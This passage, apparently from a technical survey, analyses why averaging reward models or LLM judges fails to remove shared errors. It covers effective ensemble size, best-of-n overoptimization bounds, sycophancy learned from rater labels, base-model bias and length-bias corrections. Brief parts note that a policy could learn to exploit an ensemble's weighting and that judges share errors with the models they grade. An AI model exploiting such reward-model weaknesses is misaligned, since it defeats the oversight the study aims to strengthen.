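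The strict threshold explains part of the loss. Policies that abstained equally often because of random rejections refused 19% (Qwen) and 50% (Llama) of the former capitals. Yue and Vance tested the vote only on short factual questions and only at this threshold, but a more lenient one would have let through more wrong answers.

More accurate judges may still share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that leading commercial models made fewer mistakes than open-weight judges on RewardBench, but had more of their remaining mistakes in common, even when they came from different companies.

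## Why averaging leaves a shared error in place

When ensemble members make the same mistake, simple algebra predicts that averaging their scores will leave it in place, as happened with the long summaries and unexplained lists. Afrin and Shihab set out this algebra for reward models and extend it to best-of-n selection. They fix the prompt and look at how the errors vary between answers.

### The variance of the average error

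Let eⱼ = c + uⱼ be the total error of member j on an answer, with c the shared error and uⱼ the individual error. Suppose that an ensemble has J members, that each member's error has mean zero and variance σ² over the answers to a prompt, and that the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. Here there are J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρσ². Averaging the errors divides this total by J², so the mean error ē has the variance

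Var(ē) = [Jσ² + J(J − 1)ρσ²] / J² = σ² · (1/J + (J − 1)/J · ρ)

If each of n ensemble members has error variance σ², and the errors of any two members have correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is σ²/n + (1 − 1/n)ρσ². As the ensemble grows, the first term shrinks toward zero and the second approaches ρσ². With five members and a correlation of 0.5, the variance is 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.6 times that of a single member. Adding members can bring this ratio closer to 0.5 but never below it.

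The mean of J independent members would have an error variance of σ²/J. The effective ensemble size is the number of independent members that would give the variance the actual ensemble has:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

Five members with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 5/3, or 1.67, independent ones. For positive ρ, the effective size can never exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation ρ | Variance with 5 members | Variance with 20 members | Lowest possible variance | Largest effective size |
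|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20σ² | 0.05σ² | 0 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 0.36σ² | 0.24σ² | 0.20σ² | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.60σ² | 0.53σ² | 0.50σ² | 2 |
| 0.8 | 0.84σ² | 0.81σ² | 0.80σ² | 1.25 |

If the shared and individual errors are independent of one another, the covariance between two members is simply Var(c), and the formula becomes

Var(ē) = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

The floor is therefore the variance of the shared error, which averaging does not reduce at all.

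The result is much older than reward models. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is as informative as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit on this number tends to be very low. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the same effective-size formula to panels of language models and found that nine judges provided about two effective votes. *DICE* (2021) gives a more general version from the 1990s, which doesn't require the members to be equally accurate. It replaces σ² with the average variance and ρσ² with the average covariance, and adds a term for the members' average bias, which does not depend on the number of members.

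An ensemble's effective size depends on the answers as well as on the models. Suppose every member adds 0.3 points per 100 words, and the members' individual errors have a variance of 0.05. If the answers' lengths have a standard deviation of 20 words, the shared error has a variance of 0.0036, the correlation between members' errors is 0.07, and five members are equivalent to almost four independent ones. With a standard deviation of 100 words, the correlation is 0.64 and five members are equivalent to 1.4. An ensemble can look diverse on answers of similar length and lose most of that diversity once a policy starts to produce answers of more varied length.

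### Three models and two answers

This invented example shows a single choice between two answers. Answer A is 100 words long and has a true reward of 1.0, while answer B is padded to 300 words and has a true reward of 0.6. Three reward models all add 0.3 points per 100 words, which gives A a bonus of 0.3 and B a bonus of 0.9. The models' individual errors are +0.3, −0.1 and −0.2 on A, and −0.2, +0.3 and −0.1 on B. The last two columns show the scores after the length bonus is subtracted.

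| | A, raw | B, raw | A, corrected | B, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.4 |
| Model 2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Model 3 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Mean | 1.30 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Median | 1.20 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Minimum | 1.10 | 1.30 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Mean − s | 1.08 | 1.28 | 0.78 | 0.38 |

With the raw scores, all four rules choose B, the worse answer. The individual errors cancel exactly in the mean, but B's length bonus is 0.6 points larger than A's, while its true reward is only 0.4 points lower. A heavier penalty on the spread would not help, because the three models' scores have the same spread for both answers (s = 0.22).

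The rules agree because they have a property in common. If every member's score for an answer rises by some amount, the combined score rises by the same amount, whether the rule takes the mean, the median, the minimum or the mean minus a multiple of the spread. Writing f for the rule, we get

f(q + c + u₁, …, q + c + u_J) = q + c + f(u₁, …, u_J)

The rule works only on the individual errors. It passes the shared error on in full, exactly as it passes on the true reward.

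Model 1 alone would have chosen A because its individual errors outweighed the length bonus. The ensemble removed these errors and so made the wrong choice more reliable. Subtracting the length bonus makes all four rules choose A, but model 2 alone then ties the two answers at 0.9. Both methods are needed in this example because the correction removes only the shared error and the ensemble removes only the individual ones.

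### Disagreement measures only the individual errors

A developer might hope that the members' disagreement would at least give a warning. Afrin and Shihab measure disagreement on an answer as the variance D of the members' scores around their mean. Both q and c are the same for every member, so they drop out of the difference between a member's score and the mean:

rⱼ − r̄ = uⱼ − ū

With independent individual errors, the expected disagreement is then

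E[D] = (J − 1)/J · Var(u) = σ² · (J − 1)/J · (1 − ρ)

Differences between the members' constants for the prompt add to the disagreement D, but the shared error does not. For five members whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the expected disagreement is 0.4σ², which is the part of one member's error variance that averaging removes. The other 0.6σ² remains in the mean.

The same split holds on every single answer, and Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, trace it to a 1994 identity by Krogh and Vedelsby:

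(r̄ − q)² = average of (rⱼ − q)² − D

The left side is the squared error of the ensemble, and the first term on the right is the average squared error of its members. In the example, the disagreement D is 0.047 for both answers, but the squared error of the mean is nine times as large for B (0.81) as for A (0.09). *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), which uses the identity for combined forecasts, notes that an ensemble beats its average member exactly to the extent that the members disagree. This gives the gain from averaging but not the size of the remaining error. Wood and colleagues add that this form of the identity requires squared error and a plain mean, so it does not carry over to taking the minimum score.

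An ensemble with higher disagreement can even be more accurate. With five members, Var(c) = 0.1 and Var(u) = 1, the expected disagreement is 0.8 and the error variance of the mean is 0.3. Swapping the two variances lowers the expected disagreement to 0.08 but raises the error variance to 1.02.

Disagreement is still useful when the shared error is about the same on both sides of a comparison. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied ensembles of language models that simulate users in different countries, and found that much of the shared error was constant across countries. Comparing two countries cancels that constant error, and disagreement predicted errors in comparisons better than errors in absolute levels. But discarding the 20% of comparisons with the most disagreement only reduced the share of invalid comparisons from 63.7% to 54.8%.

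Choosing members by how well they agree with the others can make the problem worse. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (2026) shows for classifiers that disagreement with the consensus counts a member's private errors in full but subtracts the errors it shares with the majority. If the majority is wrong on 10% of cases, a member that makes exactly those mistakes never disagrees with it, while a member that makes no mistakes disagrees 10% of the time. Ranking by agreement is reliable only when the consensus is rarely wrong. The same work proves that label noise that affects both classes equally creates no shared bias, which fits the earlier point about randomly flipped labels.

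### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

A more elaborate statistic would not solve the problem. Afrin and Shihab prove that the members' scores contain no information that separates a shared error from true reward, unless one makes further assumptions. Take any function h(x, y) of the prompt and answer, and move it from the errors to the true reward:

q′ = q + h and eⱼ′ = eⱼ − h for every member j

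Each score is the sum of the two, apart from a constant for the prompt, so

q′ + eⱼ′ = q + h + eⱼ − h = q + eⱼ

Every score stays the same, and so does anything calculated from the scores, including their correlations and disagreement. But the true reward changes, and the best answer may change too. The proof requires h to average zero over the answers to a prompt. This is only a convention, since adding the same constant to every answer's score doesn't change which answer scores highest.

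In the example, h can be the length bonus. The six raw scores fit true rewards of 1.0 and 0.6 plus a bonus for padding. They fit equally well with true rewards of 1.3 and 1.5 and no shared error, in which case the longer answer is better and subtracting the bonus would be a mistake. More reward models of the same kind would only repeat the pattern.

In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four language models from different families answered 198 difficult science questions and were unanimously wrong on six, of which the paper counts four as genuine shared errors. On one of these, the reference answer gave an energy per gram, but all four models gave it as 1,900 kJ per mole, so no check based on agreement could have flagged the error.

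One way past the limit is to use evidence from outside the ensemble, such as new human labels or a test that a program can run. The other is to assume something about how quality and bias affect the members. *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models acting as judges. It analyses the correlations among the judges' scores to extract several hidden factors that influence many judges at once. By default, it treats the factor behind the strongest shared variation as quality, on the assumption that biases are weaker or affect only some of the judges.

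With 11 to 20 judges, this reduced the average error on all six rating datasets, by 17% on average compared with the plain mean. On a dataset of peer reviews, one factor that the method classed as bias had a correlation of 0.49 with review length, although nobody had specified length as a bias to look for. But on three of the six datasets with categories or preferences, the same version of the method was less accurate than the plain mean, and a second version for such data did better.

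These results depend on the assumption, so they do not contradict the proof. If length caused most of the shared variation, the method would score length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when that might happen. Their guarantee also requires quality and bias to affect the judges in clearly different patterns. In the three-model example, a point of true reward and a point of length bonus each raise all three scores by one point, so the patterns are identical and the guarantee does not apply.

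### How selection magnifies the remaining error

An error variance describes a typical answer, but best-of-n favours answers whose error is large and positive. Afrin and Shihab bound this effect for an ensemble that selects by the mean score r̄. Let v be the variance of the mean error, and suppose that large errors are at least as rare as under a normal distribution with that variance. The selected answer y_best then satisfies

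E[r̄(x, y_best) − q(x, y_best)] ≤ b̄ + √(2v · log n)

where b̄ is the members' average constant for the prompt. The expected loss in true reward, compared with the best of the n answers, is at most

2 · √(2v · log n)

The proof is short. For any t > 0, the exponential of t times the largest error is at most the sum of the exponentials for all n answers. The assumption about large errors limits the expected value of each term to exp(t²v/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

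E[largest error] ≤ (log n)/t + t · v/2

and the right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 · log n / v), where it equals √(2v · log n). The selected answer's error cannot exceed the largest one. The second bound has the factor 2 because the best answer may have been underrated as well.

Since v = σ²/J_eff for normally distributed errors, an ensemble choosing among n to the power J_eff answers has the same bound as a single model choosing among n. For n = 16, an ensemble of five independent members reaches the single model's bound at about a million answers. With a correlation of 0.5 between members, it reaches that bound at about 100.

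These figures compare upper limits, and actual errors can be much smaller. In simulations with normal errors, Afrin and Shihab found that the largest error reached at most 79% of its limit, the overstatement of the selected answer at most 56%, and the loss in true reward at most 12%. For independent normal errors, the largest error does grow with the square root of log n, but the same growth is not proven for the loss in true reward.

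The bound also requires the n answers to come from a distribution on which the errors behave as assumed, though the answers need not be independent. It extends to a search that reacts to earlier scores only if the errors keep behaving this way at each step, and Afrin and Shihab do not claim this for a policy that trains against the ensemble.

The assumption that large errors are rare is essential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied a score that is the sum of true reward and an independent error. A heavy-tailed error takes extreme values much more often than a normally distributed one. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true reward is not, selecting for ever higher scores eventually brings no gain in true reward, because almost every extreme score comes from an extreme error. If the error's tails are light enough and true reward has no upper limit,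 the same selection raises true reward without limit.

Kwa and colleagues found that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha's scores on 16,000 answers from a Llama model were close to normally distributed. This is mildly reassuring, but they examined scores rather than errors, and they doubt that errors are independent of true reward in practice. For example, a length bonus may make the two dependent, because padding can raise the score while lowering true reward.

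### When members share a bias in different strengths

So far the shared error has been equal for all members, but the aggregation rule matters if one reward model adds more points for length than another. Suppose two models have no individual errors and add 0.3 and 0.1 points per 100 words. They give answer A scores of 1.3 and 1.1, and answer B scores of 1.5 and 0.9. The mean is 1.2 for both answers, a tie. The minimum is 1.1 for A and 0.9 for B, and the mean minus one standard deviation gives the same result. Both conservative rules choose A, the better answer, because they reduce the length bonus from an average of 0.2 points per 100 words to 0.1.

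This partial protection depends on where the members agree. The calculation assumed that their length bonuses start from zero words. If the two models agree on 200-word answers and add or subtract points from there, A gets 0.7 and 0.9, and B gets 0.9 and 0.7. The minimum is now 0.7 for both answers, no better than the mean. It limits the reward for B's extra length, but it also applies the larger of the two penalties for A's brevity. In this setting, the minimum helps to choose between a long answer and a very long one, but not between a short answer and a long one.

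Weights can remove the bias completely if some of them are negative. They must sum to 1, so that true reward keeps its scale, and the weighted length bonus must be zero. For bonuses of 0.3 and 0.1, the solution is −0.5 and 1.5:

−0.5 · 0.3 + 1.5 · 0.1 = 0

The combined scores are then −0.5 · 1.3 + 1.5 · 1.1 = 1.0 for A and −0.5 · 1.5 + 1.5 · 0.9 = 0.6 for B, which equal the true rewards. Scoring an answer this way doesn't require measuring its length.

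These weights also increase noise. If the models' individual errors are independent, their variances are multiplied by the squared weights, so the combined variance is 0.25 + 2.25 = 2.5 times that of one model, compared with 0.5 times for the plain mean. The noise increases as the two bonuses get closer. Bonuses of 0.3 and 0.25 would require weights of −5 and 6, making the variance 61 times that of one model. If the bonuses are equal, no weights can remove them, because any weights that sum to 1 leave the bonus unchanged. A negative weight on the first model also rewards answers that it wrongly marks down, and a policy could learn to write them.

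Cancelling the bias completely is therefore rarely the best choice. Afrin and Shihab note that the weights with the lowest total error variance are proportional to Γ⁻¹1, where 1 is a vector of ones and Γ, for normal errors, is the covariance matrix of the members' errors. If answer lengths have a standard deviation of 200 words and the individual errors have a variance of 0.05, the best weights for the two models are about −0.12 and 1.12, which give a total variance of 0.087. The less biased model on its own does almost as well, at 0.090, while full cancellation gives 0.125 and the plain mean gives 0.185.

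Choosing any of these weights requires knowing the members' bonuses or the covariance of their errors. A developer can't calculate either from the scores alone, because calculating an error requires the true reward. A developer who already knows each model's length bonus could instead subtract it directly from that model's scores, without the added noise.

Afrin and Shihab compared several selection rules on the GSM8K maths problems. A very small language model wrote 32 solutions to each of 120 test problems, and five reward models scored them. Selecting by the mean score found a correct solution for 12 problems. The minimum, a penalty on disagreement and nonnegative covariance-based weights each found one for 13, CARE for 11, and the best single model for 9. None of the rules differed reliably from the mean. The five-member ensemble raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage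 points over the average for single models, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8. The test could not have detected small differences between rules, because only 3% of the solutions were correct and 59% of the problems had no correct solution.

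## How much the errors of different reward models overlap

Averaging five reward models reduces error as much as averaging 3.6 independent ones if their errors have a correlation of 0.1, but only as much as averaging 1.7 if the correlation is 0.5. Averaging leaves shared errors in place, but an ensemble could still help if a developer can find members that are different enough. Whether such members can be found depends on why the errors overlap.

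### Four sources of overlap

Reward models can make the same mistake because the people who labelled the answers share a preference, or because the models learn from the same dataset, with the same gaps. If the dataset never compares a padded answer with an equally good short one, no model in the ensemble learns that padding adds nothing. Reward models built on the same base model (the pretrained language model from which training starts) also inherit its associations. Even different base models can share associations, because developers pretrain them on similar text, much of it from the web.

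| Source of overlap | New fine-tuning seed | New base model | New preference dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' preferences | no change | no change | helps only if the new raters judge differently |
| Gaps in the preference dataset | no change | no change | helps |
| Base model | no change | helps | no change |
| Similar pretraining text | no change | helps only as far as the texts differ | no change |

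Fine-tuning with a new seed takes the least compute of any way to add an ensemble member, but it removes none of the four. Eisenstein and colleagues did more by pretraining members separately, but they used the same kind of web text for every run and the same labels for every member.

### When the labels contain the bias

The raters' preferences are the hardest source for an ensemble to deal with, because a reward model can pick up the error without making any mistake in learning. Shapira and colleagues work this out for sycophancy. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let y₁ be an answer that agrees and y₀ one that corrects the user. The bias of the labels on this prompt is

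B(x) = average of log [P(y₁ beats y₀) / (1 − P(y₁ beats y₀))]

over all such pairs, where P is the probability that an annotator prefers the first answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the logarithm is exactly the score difference r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₀) that reproduces P. A reward model that fits the labels perfectly therefore scores agreeing answers higher by B(x) on average. If annotators choose agreement 60% of the time in every such pair, the gap is 0.41 points.

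This argument holds for any seed, architecture or base model. Two reward models that both fit the labels perfectly can differ only by a constant for each prompt, so an ensemble of them is no better than one model. More labels from the same annotators would only bring the models closer to that state.

Real reward models fit imperfectly, and Shapira and colleagues bound how much this matters:

average score gap ≥ B(x) − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

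Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting P on these pairs, and all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the subtracted term is 0.22. Any label bias larger than 0.22 remains in every ensemble member that fits this well.

Annotators can prefer agreement in most comparisons without creating the gap. Suppose they prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the correction is excellent. They then prefer agreement in 54% of all comparisons, yet B(x) is −0.09 and the reward favours correction.

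The researchers tested how often reward models score agreeing with a user's mistake above correcting it. For each of a set of factual questions containing such a mistake, they generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As n grew, best-of-n selection chose more sycophantic answers on those prompts and less sycophantic answers on the others.

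The rates were similar for reward models with different architectures, as one would expect if the bias came from the labels. But models with similar rates could still favour agreement on different prompts, and averaging their scores could then cancel part of the bias.

Using raters who did not write the prompts might also help. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, since that person may believe the mistake in the prompt.

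### What the base model contributes

The base model's influence is easier to isolate, because researchers can hold the preference data fixed. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares ten leading open reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. It uses the method from *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), which poses a question that invites a one-word answer and scores every token in the reward model's vocabulary as the reply.

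On a prompt for the greatest thing ever, a reward model based on Gemma gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", while one based on Llama, from the same developer and trained on the same preference data, gave them to variants of "Freedom". The choice of base model accounted for 27% of the variance in how differently the reward models ranked tokens. Across 27 prompts for something good, the Llama group ranked words about achievement higher and the Gemma group ranked words about relationships higher. The pattern reversed across 27 prompts for something bad, such as the worst thing ever. The pretrained models' word probabilities already differed in the same way before any preference training. When Christian and colleagues trained new reward models on both bases with identical data and settings, the difference appeared again, and it persisted when they varied the source and amount of data.

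This gives some support to ensembles with mixed base models. A leaning that comes from Llama is a shared error if every member is a Llama model, but partly averages out if some members are not. However, "Love" and "Freedom" are both acceptable answers, so the experiment measures differences in preference rather than error. It also compares the two families only with each other, so it cannot reveal a mistake that both make.

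### Language models from different developers

Finding shared mistakes requires questions with known answers, and the largest studies of this kind concern general language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. The average was 42% on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where random choice among the wrong options would give 13%, and 60% on HELM, where it would give 33%.

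Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so models should agree more often than random choice would predict. Comparing pairs of models is more informative. In a regression on the HELM data, coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement by 2.2 percentage points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed 13.5 points more often than an average pair. On the Hugging Face data, a shared company added 6.6 points, a shared architecture 7.6, and high accuracy in both models 5.0. Choosing ensemble members from different companies therefore reduces overlap somewhat, but choosing the most accurate models increases it. Errors in the answer key could explain part of the effect of accuracy, because accurate models would agree on right answers that the key marks as wrong.

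Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, calculated from the probabilities they assign to all the options. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies, if their mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are right on 60% of four-option questions, chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4²/3 = 0.41. If their observed agreement is 65%, κ is 0.40.

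The researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions explained little of this trend, which was stronger in models trained to follow instructions.

Goel and colleagues also asked nine language models to judge other models' free-text answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjustment for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was ten percentage points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Kim and colleagues explain that such a bias can arise because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model under test marks the mistake as correct. An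 evaluator in an ensemble can therefore share errors with the policy as well as with the other members.

Both studies measure similarity with multiple-choice tests, and Goel and colleagues note that they found a correlation between similarity and judges' scores but did not show causation. Newer models may have the same problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

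### Panels of judges

Kohli measured how much the errors of nine language models from seven families overlap. The models judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. RewardBench tests the task that reward models perform, using pairs of answers in which the better one is known. The other three datasets test textual reasoning, and for these Kohli took the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct. The last column of the table shows the results for a simulated panel whose members have the same error rates as the real models on easy, medium and hard items but err independently.

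| Dataset | Effective votes | Accuracy of nine-judge vote | Best single judge | Vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Some items are harder than others, which makes even independent judges err together. In Kohli's human comparison, which gives a rough measure of this effect, ten labels drawn at random from each item's human annotations were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. This corresponds to an error correlation of 0.08 to 0.16. The average correlation between the language models on the same datasets was 0.33 to 0.39, so difficulty explains only part of the models' correlation.

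Mixing judges from different model families helped little. On MNLI, the error correlation was only 0.05 higher for judges from the same family than for judges from different families. The three pairs with the most similar errors were all from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. The difference between same-family and different-family judges was larger on RewardBench, at 0.11. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number of votes on MNLI to 1.93, and asking the judges to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94.

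Errors overlap less in other panels. The ten judges in the main experiment of *Agreement Overstates Evidence* had an average error correlation of 0.21, so together they provide about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Even so, in up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, the difference was statistically significant only if one ignored the shared errors.

### Measurements on reward models

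All these figures describe general models or prompted judges on fixed items, not an ensemble of reward models under optimization. Afrin and Shihab came closer to that setting in August 2026, with trained reward models and best-of-n selection. They used five reward models, three based on DeBERTa, one on Gemma and one on Mistral, and had two very small language models write up to 32 answers per prompt. They used a separate reward model based on Llama as a stand-in for the true reward.

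An ensemble of four reward models (two DeBERTa models, Gemma and Mistral) had an effective size of 1.56 on one policy's answers and 1.49 on the other's. Pairs of DeBERTa models had an effective size of only 1.09 to 1.16. The audit included no pair from different families, so it doesn't show how much mixing families helps.

The figure of 1.5 also depends on the Llama model used as the stand-in, because any error in its score enters every member's measured error equally and looks like a shared error. Suppose four members have an error variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.3, which gives an effective size of 2.1. If the stand-in adds independent noise with a variance of 0.5, the measured variance is 1.5, the measured covariance is 0.8, and the effective size appears to be 1.54. The stand-in can also make the ensemble look better than it is. If it rewards length just as the members do, the measurement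 misses their common bias.

Afrin and Shihab prove that two stand-ins with independent errors would solve the first problem. Their method computes each ensemble member's errors against each stand-in, then takes the covariance between the two sets of errors, which cancels the stand-ins' noise. This worked in simulation, but suitable stand-ins are hard to find. On open-ended prompts, scores from two reward models of different families had a rank correlation of −0.21.

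The GSM8K audit described in the previous section avoids the difficulty for quality, because a program can check the answers. It covered 320 problems and all 31 possible combinations of the five reward models, with solutions from a policy of only 360 million parameters. Averaging over every combination of a given size separates the effect of ensemble size from the effect of which models are in the ensemble. Correct selections rose by the 2.8 percentage points already mentioned, and no aggregation rule reliably beat the plain mean.

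The ensemble had a clearer effect on overstatement, the amount by which the selected answer's score exceeds its quality. Overstatement fell by 0.107, with a 95% interval of 0.080 to 0.139. The ensemble reduced overstatement more than it improved the choice of answers, and the audit with the Llama stand-in showed the same pattern. Because the audit used one task and such a weak policy, it does not show how large either gain would be for a current model.

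### The value of a partial gain

Defenders of ensembles can accept most of these numbers, because an ensemble with an effective size of 1.5 still removes a third of the error variance, and no one has to identify the errors in advance. The gain also grows quickly as the overlap falls. Kohli calculates that halving the correlation between the nine judges, from 0.39 to 0.20, would raise their effective number from 2.2 to 3.5.

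Defenders of ensembles can also object to the comparison with the best single judge, which beat Kohli's panel on three of four datasets. Identifying that judge requires labelled answers, and Kohli did so on the same items used for the test. Afrin and Shihab chose their best single reward model on separate data. That model then selected fewer correct solutions than the mean score of all five models, though the difference was not reliable, and it overstated the quality of its selections by 0.104 more than the mean did. A developer without labels should compare the ensemble with an average member, which the ensemble usually beats.

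This reply works only for errors that differ at least partly between members, not for a preference that all of them learned from the raters. In that case, the correlation between the members' errors approaches 1 as they fit the labels better. An audit that takes its correct answers from the same raters can miss this shared error entirely. Kohli recommends calculating the effective size of every panel and treating its results with caution when that size is below half the number of judges. All the panels of judges described here, and the ensemble of four reward models, fall below that threshold.

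## Whether length is a bias or a sign of quality

When reward models learn raters' preference for longer answers, that preference is an error only to the extent that the extra length does not improve the answers. A longer answer may repeat itself, or it may cover a case that the shorter one leaves out. Subtracting the effect of length from the scores treats both kinds of answer alike.

### What the regression removes

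Measure length ℓ in units of 100 words, and suppose that a reward model adds an undeserved 0.2 points per unit to the true reward q:

r = q + 0.2ℓ

Suppose also that fuller answers tend to be better, so that true reward rises with length too:

q = 0.1ℓ + v

where v is the part of quality that has nothing to do with length. Together these give r = v + 0.3ℓ. A regression of the scores on length finds a slope of 0.3, and subtracting it leaves

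r − 0.3ℓ = v = q − 0.1ℓ

The correction removes the 0.2 per 100 words that was bias, but also the 0.1 that reflected better quality. Suppose one answer has 200 words and v = 0.2, and another has 600 words and v = 0. Their true rewards are 0.4 and 0.6, so the longer answer is better. The raw scores of 0.8 and 1.8 exaggerate the difference but rank the answers correctly. The corrected scores are 0.2 and 0, so the worse answer now ranks first.

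More generally, if true reward rises by *a* per unit of length and the reward model adds an undeserved *b*, raw scores overvalue each unit by *b* and fully corrected scores undervalue it by *a*. The correction reduces the error only if *a* is smaller than *b*, as it is here. With *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.1, it would double the error. The regression slope is 0.3 in both cases, and we cannot tell from the scores which case applies. Afrin and Shihab proved this ambiguity for shared errors in general.

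### When the zero-margin assumption is plausible

Huang and colleagues' zero-margin assumption means that a = 0 in this notation. They consider it valid for a general set of prompts, but not necessarily for each prompt. If true reward rises by 0.1 per unit of length on half of the prompts and falls by 0.1 on the other half, and answer lengths are distributed alike in both halves, the pooled slope is 0.2, and subtracting it removes exactly the undeserved bonus on every prompt.

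The assumption is thus most plausible for a broad mixture of prompts in which requests for detail and requests for brevity roughly balance. It is also plausible for simple factual questions whose answers differ only in harmless extra wording. It is doubtful for requests for explanations, instructions or advice, where a short answer is more likely to omit something useful. On hard maths problems, the true margin can favour the shorter answer. In *Unlocking the Critic*, long solutions were more often wrong than short ones, so part of the fall in score with length reflected a real difference in correctness.

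Whether length counts as spurious also depends on what else one measures. Lamparth and colleagues call a feature spurious if it adds no information about expected true reward once the prompt and the other measured features are known. By this definition, length could go from relevant to spurious once one also measures how much relevant information an answer contains. They add that preference data alone is not enough to fully identify which features contribute to quality.

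Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate length from information. They had GPT-4 answer the AlpacaEval instructions under different prompts and judge the results against its own standard answers. Repeating an answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate fell below 50%. Answers filled with broad, unrelated details also lost more often than they won. But detailed answers beat standard ones, which beat concise ones. A prompt that asked for detail, relevance and logic together raised GPT-4's win rate from 50% to 70.2%.

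These results suggest that the judge rewarded content rather than length itself. However, the experiment measured information by conditional entropy, which rose with word count, so it did not fully separate content from length. GPT-4's preferences may also differ from people's. In one example from Hu and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred a long discussion of whether a tweet was offensive, while a human preferred the concise answer.

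There is also evidence that reward models learn a stronger preference for length than their labels justify. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 between length and score for a standard reward model, although its training data had no explicit preference for length. This makes it harder to attribute the whole correlation to the raters' judgement, but the correlation alone cannot show how much of it is bias.

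### What corrections cost when the longer answer is better

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* that how a reward model should treat length depends on the question. A request for a simple explanation may call for a fuller answer than a question about what makes garlic spicy. They trained reward models on WebGPT, a dataset of human judgements of long answers, and tested two existing remedies that act during training. One balances the data so that the preferred answer is shorter as often as it is longer. The other, Odin, trains separate output layers for quality and length and discards the length score. The third remedy in the table, which is their own, adjusts the weight of length to the prompt.

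| Reward model | Overall accuracy | Errors when raters preferred the longer answer | Errors when raters preferred the shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| Odin | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Prompt-dependent | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

Both existing remedies lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the errors on pairs in which raters preferred the longer answer. Bu and colleagues call these pairs "length-sensitive" and treat length as a legitimate factor in them. But they sorted the pairs only by which answer won, not by what the prompt asked for, so the group also includes pairs in which padding swayed the rater. Some of the new "errors" may therefore be better judgements than the raters' labels.

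The balanced reward model gained 27 percentage points on pairs where the shorter answer wins and lost 25 on pairs where the longer one wins. Its overall accuracy on WebGPT fell because the longer answer wins more often there. Length corrections raised overall accuracy on RewardBench, where the shorter answer is usually right. Overall accuracy therefore depends as much on the mix of pairs in a benchmark as on the correction.

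Shinoda and colleagues avoid this problem by reporting the two kinds of pair separately. Their April 2026 comparison, run to test their method of fixing neurons, includes the fixed length penalty and LOWESS. The first two columns of figures give accuracy on RewardBench, and the last two come from RM-Bench, where the wrong answer in each hard comparison has the better style.

| Reward model and correction | Right answer longer | Right answer shorter | Easy | Hard |
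|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, raw | 89.9% | 89.3% | 86.7% | 45.7% |
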